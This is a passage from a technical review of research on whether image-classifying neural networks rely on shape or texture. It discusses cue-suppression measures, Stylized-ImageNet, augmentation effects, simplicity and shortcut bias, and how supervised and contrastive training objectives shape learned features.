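In July 2026, Jiang, Luo and colleagues raised a different problem in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. When an alteration suppresses a cue, the loss of accuracy depends both on how much the network relies on that cue and on how much information about the category the alteration destroys. The losses from two alterations are therefore comparable only if both destroy similar amounts of that information.

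Burgert and colleagues verified that a filter weakens texture and that shuffling disrupts shape, but their measures don't put the two kinds of damage on a common scale. When Jiang and colleagues moved a picture five pixels sideways, the measures of shape preservation fell sharply, although the object was just as recognisable.

They therefore devised the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder an alteration makes it to tell categories apart. The calculation uses no neural network. It divides each image into 21 overlapping regions (the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths). Wavelets measure the strength of patterns at various scales and orientations within each region. A statistical procedure then finds up to 15 combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered images. These combinations define a fixed space in which each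 image, altered or not, is a point.

If the categories are easy to tell apart, their points form tight clusters that lie far from one another. The quantity J expresses this as a ratio:

J = S_B / S_W

S_B = Σ_k n_k ‖μ_k − μ‖²

S_W = Σ_k Σ_(i in k) ‖z_i − μ_k‖²

Here z_i is the point for image i, μ_k is the centre of category k, n_k is the number of images in that category, and μ is the centre of all the images. S_B measures how far the category centres lie from the overall centre, and S_W how widely images scatter around the centre of their own category. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The index is then

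SDI = 1 − J(suppressed) / J(clean)

If blurring reduced J from 4 to 1, for example, the SDI would be 0.75. An SDI of zero means the categories are as separable as before, and an SDI of one means their centres coincide.

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels whether or not an edge lies between them. They disrupted shape with grid distortion, which warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber. They applied both at many strengths, calculated the SDI for each, and compared accuracy at similar SDI values. All five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. They conclude that, for these alterations, CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

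The reversal is due in good part to the choice of alterations, not only to the matching. Before any matching, with blur and distortion each at one representative strength, four of the five CNNs already did worse with blur. ResNet-50 kept 64 per cent of its accuracy with blur and 72 per cent with distortion. Only EfficientNet did better with blur, keeping 75 per cent compared with 73 per cent with distortion. The six-by-six shuffle had left the standard ResNet-50 with 28 per cent. Distortion does much less harm, probably because it leaves contours connected that shuffling would break.

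Blur also damages contours. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, Gaussian blur at the same representative strength preserved only 66 per cent of the shape, compared with 80 per cent for the bilateral filter. The CNNs may therefore have lost some of their accuracy because shape was weaker. The matched comparison included only these two alterations, so it can't show whether texture would still come first with a bilateral filter and shuffled patches.

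The matching depends on handcrafted wavelet features. Two alterations with the same SDI do equal damage to the separation between categories as measured with wavelets, but a network or a person may separate the categories differently. If the wavelet measurements tolerate blur but not warping, a given SDI will pair heavy blur with mild warping, and any network would then look dependent on texture. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but these replaced J and kept the wavelets. They limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, images and reference features that they used.

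They also tested five vision transformers. At the representative strength of either alteration, the transformers kept 84 per cent of their accuracy on average, while the CNNs kept 68 per cent under blur and 72 per cent under distortion. They then used the networks' internal activity to predict brain scans of eight people who had viewed the original photographs. Both alterations impaired the predictions more for CNNs than for transformers. Suppression had therefore changed the CNNs' representations as well as their final choice of label, but this doesn't establish which cue those representations mainly carry.

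### Preference and reliance

Different measurements can give very different results for a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods. Burgert et al. and Kim et al. both tested a version trained for 600 epochs on ImageNet, apparently with the same recipe.

| Measurement | Standard training | Modern training | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias on hybrid images | 22% | 21% | Kim and colleagues |
| Accuracy kept with texture weakened | 80% | 87% | Burgert and colleagues |
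| Accuracy kept with local shape disrupted | 28% | 62% | Burgert and colleagues |
| Sensitivity to isolated shape | 0.56 | 0.83 | Kim and colleagues |
| Sensitivity to isolated texture | 0.57 | 0.67 | Kim and colleagues |

The modern network is much better than the standard network at recognising isolated shapes and handling disrupted ones, but the two respond almost identically to hybrid images, in which shape and texture conflict. Testing only on hybrids would therefore suggest that the new training had almost no effect.

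Which cue a network prefers when shape and texture conflict is a separate question from how much it relies on each in ordinary recognition, so the networks' choice of texture in the 2018 tests is compatible with their large accuracy losses on shuffled patches. It is well established that standard ImageNet CNNs prefer texture in the hybrid images, even if the images exaggerate that preference. Researchers still disagree about which cue these networks rely on more in ordinary photographs, because the answer depends on the method used to suppress each cue.

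Anyone who claims that a network "represents objects by their texture" therefore has to say whether texture decides the network's output, contributes to it, or is mainly what the network encodes. Neither kind of behavioural test measures encoding directly.

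## Experiments that change the training data

Tests on a finished network can show which cue it relies on, but not why. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers train the same architecture with the same objective on different pictures, then repeat the tests.

### Removing the link between texture and label

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet itself caused the texture bias. If small patches of texture are enough to get most labels right, learning whole shapes lowers the loss only a little further. To test this, they built Stylized-ImageNet. A program repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and left the label unchanged. A ring-tailed lemur keeps its main contours, but brushstrokes replace its fur. The next lemur gets the brushstrokes of a different painting, so texture no longer helps to predict the label.

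After training on these pictures, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81 per cent on the cue-conflict images, compared with 22 per cent after training on ordinary ImageNet. In many categories it came close to the human score. Style transfer was used to make both the training pictures and the cue-conflict images, which might have given this network an advantage. Geirhos and colleagues used a different transfer method for the training pictures to reduce that risk, but the network may still have learned to ignore repainted surfaces in general.

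They also tested directly whether local patches are enough to classify ImageNet pictures. They used BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which each feature depends on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in a picture 224 pixels wide. A BagNet can add up evidence from many squares but can't learn how distant parts fit together. The table shows top-5 accuracy, the percentage of pictures for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

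| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized | Trained on Stylized, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 | 16.4 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4 | 48.9 | 4.2 | 53.0 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3 | 29.3 | 2.5 | 32.6 |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 10.9 |

With 1,000 classes, random guessing would score 0.5 per cent. The 9-pixel BagNet scored 70.0 per cent on ImageNet, so patches far too small to contain most objects' outlines hold much of the information needed to classify its images. The same design scored only 10.0 per cent on the stylized pictures. Stylizing had therefore removed most of the information in small patches, though not in larger ones. The 33-pixel BagNet still got almost half of the stylized pictures right, presumably from fragments of contour. A network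 can therefore do fairly well on Stylized-ImageNet without using an object's whole outline, and its high shape bias may partly reflect local shape.

The ResNet-50 trained on photographs scored only 16.4 per cent on stylized pictures, whereas the one trained on stylized pictures scored 82.6 per cent on photographs without further training. Photographs must therefore contain the cues that the second network had learned, but training on photographs apparently doesn't teach a network to use those cues well enough to classify pictures without relying on texture.

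Texture is still useful information. Counting only each network's best guess, the network trained on stylized images classified 60.2 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent for the ordinary one. Training on both stylized and ordinary images and then fine-tuning on ImageNet gave 76.7 per cent. It also raised the score on a test of locating objects in pictures from 70.7 to 75.1.

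### Cropping, blurring and recolouring

Networks might also favour texture because shape is harder for CNNs to learn. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. The cleanest comparison used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter (the texture) form a different, large letter (the shape). Both tasks use the same alphabet and have the same maximum score.

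Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned them with less data and in less time. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet and not from the inductive bias of CNNs. However, the experiment shows only that CNNs readily learn shape when the labels require it, not which cue they learn when either shape or texture predicts the label.

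Random cropping, a routine step in ImageNet training, is one cause of texture bias. It selects a random part of each photograph, covering between 8 and 100 per cent of the area, and resizes it to fill the frame. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues used a fixed central crop instead, shape bias rose in all four architectures they tried, for example from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent in ResNet-50 and from 28.2 to 37.5 per cent in AlexNet. But ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6 to 70.7 per cent.

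Other augmentations made ResNet-50 rely more on shape. Distorting the colours of half the training pictures raised its shape bias to 25.8 per cent, blurring them to 25.2, and adding random noise to 30.7. Rotating pictures by quarter turns made no difference. The researchers then combined the changes. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it, and all figures are percentages.

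| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
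| + alterations to more of the pictures | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + training three times as long | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Shape bias more than tripled, although the task was still to predict ImageNet labels. The share of shape answers also more than tripled, so the rise was not an artefact of the ratio, as it can be with adversarial training. The last step changed the length of training but not the pictures, so augmentation does not explain the whole rise.

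Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 5.5 points overall, mostly with the larger crops and the steps after them. Colour distortion and blur together added 11 points of shape bias without lowering accuracy. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches levelled off at about 30 per cent while shape bias rose from 36 to 62. The later steps therefore changed which cue the models followed when shape and texture conflicted more than they improved the recognition of drawn shapes.

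### Whether new data change the mechanism

*Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, disputes that better data can solve texture bias. It traces the bias to the architecture of CNNs, and not to data or optimisation alone. Kayyam (2026) gives two reasons in the accompanying slides, *CNNs Don't See Shape*. Convolutional filters respond to small neighbourhoods, and pooling, which merges the responses at nearby positions, discards the exact spatial relations that define a whole shape. On this view, augmentation makes a network's output less sensitive to particular changes but leaves "the mechanism intact", and the texture bias returns when conditions change.

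Kayyam supports this with a small experiment. In the 5,000 training images, each 28×28 pixels, every square had stripes and every circle had dots, so a network could tell them apart by shape or texture. The objects varied in size and position. The CNN classified new striped squares and dotted circles almost perfectly. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the CNN mostly classified by texture. It also did better on texture alone than on shape alone. Results were similar on textured versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

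This shows a preference for texture when both cues predict the label, but it doesn't test the claim about data, because Kayyam did not retrain the networks on pictures in which only shape predicted the label. It also doesn't clearly show that convolution causes the preference. Kayyam also trained a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and reports that texture alone worked better than shape alone across the models. An MLP has no small filters or pooling, so if it also favours texture here, the cause may be that stripes and dots are easier to tell apart than small squares and circles.

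A bias that returns after further training is also weak evidence for an architectural cause. If the data determine which cue a network uses, new data should change the cue again. For example, fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the shape bias of a CLIP transformer. Training can change how much a network relies on a cue while the architecture stays the same, as it did in the two ResNet-50 networks that Burgert and colleagues compared. Still, Kayyam is right that we can't tell from a behavioural score whether the internal features have changed.

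Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) provide better evidence that architecture matters in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*. They compared two versions of a CNN called ResNeXt-50, both trained on ImageNet. In one version, each filter sampled points spread over a wider area. They then retrained only the last layer of each network on several small collections of images. The version with wider filters did 3.1 points better on sketches and 2.1 points better on silhouettes. It did 26.5 points worse on photographs of dog breeds, presumably because breeds often differ more in their coats than in their outlines, so the cue worth using depends on the labels.

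They also widened the ordinary network's pooling after training and left its filters unchanged. They interpret the results as a shift towards shape, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points on silhouettes and fell by 0.9 on sketches. Accuracy on dog breeds fell by 12.8 points. The change may simply have disrupted a network whose filters had developed with narrower pooling.

### Planted cues that work equally well

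Nobody knows exactly how well shape and texture each predict the labels in ImageNet. A network might rely on texture because texture predicts the labels better, or because the network's design biases it toward texture. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by building datasets in which they control how often each cue matches the label.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made 100,000 pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets, two of these cues always went together. Every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so either cue alone gave the right label. The researchers trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on these sets and used probes to measure how much the networks encoded about each cue.

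The networks encoded colour better than shape, and shape better than texture. In AlexNet, some layers encoded the less favoured of the two cues less clearly than they had before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. The ranking was the same in untrained networks, where a probe could identify colours very well, shapes less well and textures least well. Training seems to build on whichever cue is easiest to decode at the start.

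Here the networks were biased toward shape over texture, the reverse of Kayyam's result. The studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different pictures and one measured what the networks encoded while the other measured their answers. But they suggest that CNNs have no fixed bias toward texture. "Shape" and "texture" cover many different cues, and some textures are easier to extract than some shapes.

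Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give a more extreme example. They made images by placing a handwritten digit above a picture of a vehicle. One class had a 0 above a car, and the other had a 1 above a truck. Four kinds of CNN, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, learned to classify these images perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the vehicles among the test images so that they no longer matched the digits, the networks' scores stayed essentially the same. When they shuffled the digits instead, the networks could no longer tell the classes apart. GoogLeNet was able to learn the vehicles, though, and distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only those pictures.

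Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions. To measure simplicity exactly, Shah and colleagues also used artificial data in which each cue is a single number. For the simplest cue, one class has positive values and the other negative, so one cut separates them. For a more complex cue, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so separating them takes four or six cuts. In one dataset, a single simple cue and 249 complex ones all predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network's ability to separate the classes to chance, while shuffling all 249 complex cues had no effect on it. Networks trained on such data without the simple cue learned the complex ones and reached 100 per cent accuracy.

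Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem for a basic case, a network with one hidden layer, trained on one simple cue, one three-band cue and many inputs of pure noise. If the network has k hidden units and d inputs, training soon gives the weights on the two cues approximately these sizes:

simple cue: 2 / √k

three-band cue: at most of order 1 / (√(dk) × log d)

The ratio between them grows at least as fast as √d, so with many inputs the three-band cue has almost no influence. Its weights barely change from their random starting values, even though both cues are perfect predictors and the network has enough capacity to learn both.

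In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work relied on semi-synthetic datasets like these because it lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish simplicity bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. For natural features, such as the ears that distinguish cats from dogs, nobody can yet count the cuts needed to separate the classes.

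Shah and colleagues' shuffling test measures whether a network uses a feature, not whether it encodes it. Their networks may therefore still have encoded some information about the vehicles, as Hermann and Lampinen's networks usually did about the cue they relied on less.

### When an easier cue beats a more accurate one

Inductive bias can make a network prefer a less accurate cue, as well as choose between equally accurate ones. This matters in practice because natural cues are rarely equally accurate. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave an MLP strings of 32 ones and zeros. The first 16 digits contained an easy cue, which a single layer can compute. The other 16 contained a hard cue, which depends on how digits combine and needs several layers. The hard cue matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but the network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched only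 80 per cent of the time.

Shah and colleagues made the simple cue in their artificial data correct 95 per cent of the time and the complex cues correct all the time. Fully connected networks still relied only on the simple cue and reached about 95 per cent accuracy on new examples, although they could have reached 100 per cent by using the complex cues. Their accuracy on the training examples was 98 per cent or more, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a better rule. None of the many training settings the researchers tried prevented this. Combining several networks, or training them on adversarially altered examples, did not make them use the complex cues either.

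*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that earlier work had often confused. A cue's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data. Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the basic experiment, each example contains two hidden numbers, a core cue and a shortcut cue. The researchers multiply each number by a chosen strength, spread it across 100 inputs, and add the two patterns together. Changing the strength changes a cue's availability but not its predictivity.

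They then compare the trained network with the best possible classifier for the same two cues:

shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut

This comparison matters for purpose-relativity. When two cues are correlated, even an optimal classifier may rely somewhat on the less predictive one. Any further reliance doesn't serve the goal of classifying accurately, so it must come from the learner or its training.

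The core cue was correct 90 per cent of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, networks relied more on the shortcut. They did so even when it was less predictive, provided its signal was strong enough. In one set of runs, the shortcut was correct 85 per cent of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong as the core cue's. Deeper networks showed a larger shortcut bias on these data. Linear networks, whose layers only add and multiply, showed relatively little. Adding a single layer with a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero (a ReLU), was enough to produce the bias.

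### What makes a cue available

A mathematical analysis in the same paper predicts this difference between linear and nonlinear networks. It uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that describes how very wide networks learn. Let a₁ and a₂ be the strengths of the two cues, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the distances of the class averages from the midpoint between the classes. A larger μ means a more predictive cue. In a linear network, changing the availability of either cue affects the solution equally, whatever their strengths. A ReLU network is more sensitive to cue 1 if

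a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

and more sensitive to cue 2 if the inequality is reversed. Strength can therefore compensate for poor prediction. A cue that is correct 90 per cent of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is correct 80 per cent of the time has a μ of about 0.84. By this formula, the worse cue dominates once its signal is about 1.5 times as strong. The derivation assumes two layers, little variation within each class and a simplified version of the ReLU kernel, so the exact threshold needn't hold for a real vision network.

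One thing that makes a feature of a picture more available is its size. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle covered more of the picture, the network relied on it too much, even when the square was more predictive. They suggest that this is why networks pick up on textures and backgrounds, which tend to cover large areas. The explanation would also fit the BagNet results, since a texture repeats the same evidence across many patches.

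They tested the idea on more natural pictures with Waterbirds, a dataset that places photographs of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The bird itself was 99 per cent predictive of the label. As the background became more predictive during training, networks made more mistakes on birds in front of the wrong background, and their mistakes increased more than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, reduced these mistakes. Networks may therefore rely on the background partly because it fills so much of the picture.

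A follow-up from February 2026, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, links shortcuts to the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel with the largest eigenvalues, which are the patterns that a network described by this kernel learns fastest. It also finds that predictivity and availability are hard to separate in practice. When the researchers made a shortcut label correlate more strongly with the true label, the shortcut's measured availability rose too. Their measure also fails when there are several shortcuts. In Waterbirds, it detected a shortcut that the network learned early but missed another that the network learned later. Removing the most available shortcut may therefore just lead the network to rely on the next one.

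### Differences that do not come from the objective

In the experiments so far, the networks could succeed without the losing cue. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, instead trained networks to report several features at once, each through its own output. The features were independent, so a network could not infer one from another. They trained most of the networks until accuracy on new examples exceeded 95 per cent for every feature, and it often reached 100 per cent.

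One MLP was trained to output an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. It learned both perfectly, but the easy feature predicted far more of the variation in its last hidden layer than the hard one did. In a plot of that layer's two main directions of variation, the examples fell into two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature was practically invisible.

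The order of learning explains part of this imbalance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but it disappeared only when they also counted every pattern among the four inputs that determine the hard feature. A network can compute a hard feature through many different intermediate steps, so much of the relevant activity doesn't correspond to the final answer. Features present in 10 per cent of the examples also took up less of the representation than equally difficult ones present in half.

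Architecture also affected what networks represented. Lampinen and colleagues trained plain CNNs and ResNets, whose extra connections let information skip layers, to report the colour, texture and shape of the same objects. The plain CNNs represented colour most strongly, while the ResNets represented shape most strongly, although colour was the easiest feature for both to learn. But when each picture contained three objects and each question had only two possible answers, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

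Changing the task has a large effect of its own. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on the same kind of pictures to report shape, texture or colour, and compared how each network arranged the pictures relative to one another. Networks trained on different tasks were less similar to each other than either was to an untrained network. After training, probes identified the cue that the labels required better than before, unless they had already identified it perfectly, and identified the other cues less well. The loss formula was the same for every task, but the labels changed what it rewarded. This supports weak purpose-relativity and is evidence against the idea that training on different data leaves a network's internal features unchanged.

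But the planted-cue experiments also show that networks trained for the same purpose can learn different features. When two cues predict the label equally well, a network's inductive bias, rather than the loss, determines which one it learns. A strong enough bias may even lead it to learn the less predictive one. Networks that compute the same features with the same accuracy can also represent them with different strengths because they learned them in a different order. Strong purpose-relativity is compatible with some of these results because it takes into account a learner's constraints as well as its goals. But even on this view, a difference between two networks' features doesn't always mean that their goals differed.

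Networks can also agree because they share an inductive bias. Four CNN designs all relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle because they all favoured simple cues, not because digits are a more natural category than trucks. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that such a bias is part of what makes learners converge.

An experimenter who changes the objective needs to know how much two networks differ when the objective stays the same. Hermann and Lampinen found that this difference can be large. On a scale where 1 means that two networks arrange the pictures in the same way, two runs of the same shape training had an average similarity of 0.62, and two runs of the same texture training had an average of only 0.41.

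## Experiments that change the objective

Several research groups have trained the same architecture on the same photographs with different losses, but it is hard to change the loss without changing anything else.

### Texture bias under different kinds of training

Hermann and colleagues suspected that ImageNet's labels might cause the texture bias. ImageNet includes many dog breeds with similar outlines, so a network has to tell them apart by details such as their coats. If the labels cause the bias, a network trained without them should rely less on texture. The researchers therefore compared supervised networks with networks trained in four ways that need no labels.

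In *rotation* training, the network learns to predict whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. *Exemplar* training makes several altered copies of each photograph by cropping it and often removing the colour. The loss is low when copies of the same photograph have more similar representations than copies of different photographs. *BigBiGAN* is a generative method in which one network turns codes into images and another turns images into codes. Both are trained against a third network, which learns to distinguish the first network's image-code pairs from the second's. *SimCLR* is a contrastive method that crops, recolours and blurs the photographs.

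These networks cannot name objects when their training ends, so the researchers froze the convolutional layers, trained new final layers to predict ImageNet labels, and then ran the cue-conflict test. The table gives the ResNet-50 results as percentages.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Texture answers | Shape answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 75.8 | 48.2 | 13.5 | 21.9 |
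| Supervised, with SimCLR's augmentation | 76.3 | 34.0 | 23.1 | 40.4 |
| SimCLR | 69.2 | 29.4 | 17.3 | 37.0 |
| Rotation | 44.4 | 29.8 | 14.2 | 32.3 |
| BigBiGAN | 55.4 | 37.7 | 17.7 | 31.9 |
| Exemplar | 41.8 | 44.7 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

SimCLR's shape bias was 15 points higher than that of ordinary supervised training, but the researchers attributed the difference more to data augmentation than to the contrastive objective. SimCLR recolours and blurs its training images, which also reduces texture bias in supervised networks. When the researchers gave a supervised network the same augmentation and training schedule, its shape bias rose by 18.5 points, to slightly above SimCLR's.

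The loss itself still had some effect. Rotation training raised AlexNet's shape bias from 29.8 to 47.0 per cent, and it also raised ResNet-50's. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a texture that looks the same at every angle doesn't help a network work out which way up a picture is. But ResNet-50's shape bias rose mainly because the network gave fewer texture answers. Its share of shape answers hardly changed, and more than half of its answers matched neither cue. BigBiGAN also had a higher shape bias, and it did give more shape answers.

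Exemplar and SimCLR both train a network to represent altered copies of the same photograph similarly, yet Exemplar had the lowest shape bias of the four label-free methods and SimCLR had the highest. The two methods differ in how they alter the copies, in the exact formula for the objective and in how long training lasts. We therefore can't reliably predict whether a network will favor shape or texture just from knowing that it was trained to match copies.

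Every score in the table also depends on final layers trained with ImageNet labels, although the experiment was meant to remove those labels from training. If texture helps to predict the labels, the final layers may give it a lot of weight even when the frozen features represent shape well. The table therefore shows how networks with different training behave when used for the same purpose, but not how much else their features encode.

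Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, found even less difference. They compared supervised CNNs, self-supervised CNNs (whose training targets come from the pictures themselves) and human observers on a range of altered images. The self-supervised networks also had a texture bias, and they tended to misclassify the same images as the supervised ones. Most coped with noise similarly poorly, although SimCLR did notably better. The strong natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this agreement. But the networks also shared a type of architecture and a set of photographs, and the self-supervised ones still needed a classifier trained on labels before they could name anything.

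### Different losses for the same labels

An experimenter can also keep the labels and change only how the loss scores the network's answers. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this with CNNs trained on ImageNet in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* One alternative loss they tried was label smoothing, which is lowest when the network is slightly less than certain of the right label. Many of the alternatives gave higher ImageNet accuracy than the standard loss.

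But when the researchers froze the networks and trained simple classifiers on their features for other tasks, the networks trained with the alternative losses did substantially worse. The more accurate networks had packed each ImageNet class into a tighter cluster, further from the others. This discards differences between images of the same class, which another task may depend on. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the whole network on the new task, the original loss made little difference.

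They also compared how the networks arranged the same pictures relative to one another, and found that the choice of loss made a visible difference only in the last few layers. This supports the weak form of purpose-relativity, because features close to the output became specialised for the training task. It also fits the weak natural abstraction hypothesis, because most of the network was much the same whichever loss was used. But all of these losses trained the networks to distinguish the same thousand classes, so the experiment changed the objective only slightly.

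### How augmentations define a contrastive objective

Contrastive training changes the objective much more, and its formula makes clear where the designer's choices enter. The usual loss is called InfoNCE. Lee (2025), in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives*, sets out the version that SimCLR uses. The training procedure takes a batch of m photographs and makes two altered copies of each. If zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the representations of the two copies of photograph i, the loss for the first copy is

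loss = −log [ exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / D ]

D = Σ_j exp(s(zᵢ, z_j′)/τ) + Σ_(j≠i) exp(s(zᵢ, z_j)/τ)

The function s is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The numerator depends only on the *positive pair*, the two copies of photograph i. The denominator D is the sum of the numerator and the terms for all the *negative pairs*, which match the first copy of photograph i with each copy of every other photograph. The fraction is between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the lower the loss. When the temperature τ is small, the loss depends mostly on the negative pairs whose representations are most similar.

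Suppose there are two photographs and τ is 0.5. Each copy then has one positive pair and two negative pairs. If the positive pair has a similarity of 0.9 and both negative pairs have 0.1, the fraction is 6.05 / (6.05 + 1.22 + 1.22) = 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. If the network represented all four copies identically, the fraction would be one third and the loss 1.10.

The formula has no term for colour, shape or texture, so these features affect the loss only through how the copies are made. With the same formula and photographs, encoding colour lowers the loss if the copies keep their original colours, because it helps the network tell photographs apart, but raises the loss if each copy gets random colours, because the network then represents two copies of the same photograph differently. The augmentations are part of the objective because they determine which differences between pictures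 the network should ignore.

Lee describes the choice of augmentation as a kind of supervision and derives a close relative of InfoNCE from a supervised problem. In that problem, each class has a prototype, the average representation of its members. The loss is low when a picture is close to its own class's prototype and far from the nearest other one:

minimise −s(z, μ_own) + λ × max s(z, μ_other)

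The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. A class average can't be calculated without labels, so Lee replaces it in the first term with the average over altered copies of a single photograph, and derives a contrastive loss as an upper bound on the result. The replacement works best when altering a photograph changes it in the same ways that switching to another photograph of the same class would. When Lee added or removed alterations in SimCLR, accuracy on ImageNet labels tended to be higher when the gap between the two averages was smaller. This may help to explain why contrastive and supervised networks behave so similarly, since the usual alterations partly substitute for labels.

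Balmaseda, Lin and Yang (2026), in *From Pixels, Without Pre-training*, trained vision transformers on ImageNet with a contrastive loss and a generative loss at once. In one pair of runs, they changed only the views that the contrastive loss compared, keeping the architecture, photographs, length of training and weight on each loss the same. A probe on the frozen network identified the ImageNet class 33.7 per cent of the time when the loss compared three original views of each photograph, and 65.3 per cent of the time when it compared three strongly augmented views. Average accuracy on eight other datasets rose from 50.9 to 77.4 per cent.

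Hermann and colleagues attribute the effect of augmentation to the data. This suits supervised training, where the labels still define the task after the images are recoloured. It fits SimCLR less well, because SimCLR's only task is to match altered copies of an image. If its augmentations count as part of its objective, their table shows that this part mattered much more than the loss formula. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, found something similar when they changed only the formula. Various contrastive losses performed about equally well, as long as there were several extra layers between the representation and the loss.

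The choice of augmentations also reflects a purpose more specifically than the choice of photographs does. Someone who recolours every copy has decided that colour is irrelevant, but a botanist who wants to sort flowers could reasonably decide that it matters.

### Features that contrastive networks fail to learn

Several properties of a photograph may survive even well-chosen augmentations, and a contrastive network may need only some of those properties to recognise the positive pair. Researchers call it *feature suppression* when a network learns some of them at the expense of others.

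Chen and colleagues built datasets in which they could control the competing features. They found that a few bits of easy information, shared by both copies of a picture, could suppress or even prevent the learning of other features. The SimCLR network in Hermann and colleagues' comparison trained on batches of 4,096 photographs, and twelve bits are enough to give every photograph in such a batch its own code. If each photograph carried a code that survived cropping and recolouring, a network could match the two copies by reading the codes and would have little reason to learn what the photographs showed.

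Natural photographs can have the same problem. Chen and colleagues found that when a picture contained several objects, the dominant one suppressed the learning of smaller ones. They also warn that learning can stall when the available augmentations can't remove the easy feature. For example, a picture's colour distribution can compete with the class of the object, and distorting the colours can make that distribution less useful.

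*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson et al., 2021) explains why minimising InfoNCE does not in general prevent feature suppression. Contrastive training shares the optimisation and architecture biases of supervised training, and the choice of positive and negative pairs adds another. Adjusting these pairs changed which features a network learned, but suppression remained common.

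Several sets of features would give a low loss, and the network often learns the simpler one, such as colour rather than shape, just as the supervised networks learned a digit and ignored a vehicle. In Chen and colleagues' extreme cases, the network fails to learn the competing features at all, so they are missing from its representation, not just unused in its output.

*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reviews work suggesting other causes of suppression, such as augmentations that destroy the information a feature depends on. It also links suppression to CLIP, which sometimes represents images with different meanings as surprisingly similar. One remedy is to add a second loss for reconstructing the input, so that the network discards less information. According to the paper, this takes too much computation for training on the scale of CLIP.

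### Matching pictures or reconstructing them

A reconstruction loss favors keeping details that a contrastive loss often favors discarding. Masked training is one way to test this difference, because filling in missing patches requires information about how the surrounding surface looks. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared masked training with contrastive training.

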